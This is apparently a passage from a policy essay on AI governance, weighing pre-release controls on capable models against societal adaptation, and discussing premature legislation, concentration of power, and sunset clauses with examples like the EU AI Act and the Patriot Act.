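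The people who have to adapt are also often not the ones who benefit. Moonshot gains users when it publishes a model, while a small hospital in another country pays for the extra security. Unless governments redistribute some of the money, the places with the oldest systems will adapt last. Telling people to be resilient can then become an excuse for not restraining anyone.

There is a reasonable case for controlling a few abilities before release and adapting to the rest. Choosing those few is difficult because a developer must predict what the model could do and how fast society could respond. Within a year, checks on DNA orders could change which abilities need control, but a hospital full of old equipment may stay vulnerable for a decade.

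### Hasty rules and concentrated power

If people believe they have only months, they may accept rules they would otherwise reject. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's writing, Narayanan and Kapoor think safety laws aimed at catastrophic AI would be premature because legislators would solve the wrong problems. They compare passing such laws now to preparing for the industrial world at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have predicted electricity or computers.

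The EU's experience partly supports them. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained nothing about general-purpose models, and the slow negotiations gave legislators time to see ChatGPT and change the text. The final Act also lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold without repeating the whole legislative process, which is a sensible precaution because more efficient designs keep reducing the computing a capable model needs.

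But waiting also has risks, and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is less convincing now than in 2025, because testers have measured what Mythos Preview can do to a computer network. A rule about publishing models this capable would address a known ability, even if nobody can say what models will do in ten years.

Controls also risk giving too much power to whoever runs them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that rules based on a fixed level of model ability would cover more and more people as costs fell, perhaps eventually individual citizens, which would be both undesirable and impractical. To stop people from running a model that fits on a gaming card, a government would have to inspect home computers. Toner offers adaptation buffers partly as a less authoritarian alternative.

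Concentration can also create new weaknesses. By collecting reports of unpatched flaws in one database, Gold Eagle gives foreign spies a strong reason to break into it, as Moussouris warned. Commey notes that controlled access can cause sudden losses if someone breaks into the provider, political interests capture it, or a service that everyone relies on fails. His baseline sets these losses at zero and varies them only in later tests, so it somewhat favors controlled access.

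When the government used such a power against Anthropic in June, it published no evidence for the order, and the company had no quick way to contest it. The restriction ended after 18 days, but a government would have less reason to lift one quickly if the company were a political opponent.

One safeguard is to give urgent rules an expiry date, which follows Collingridge's advice to make decisions that can be corrected later. Expiry dates have a mixed record. The US Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 provisions set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until 2020.
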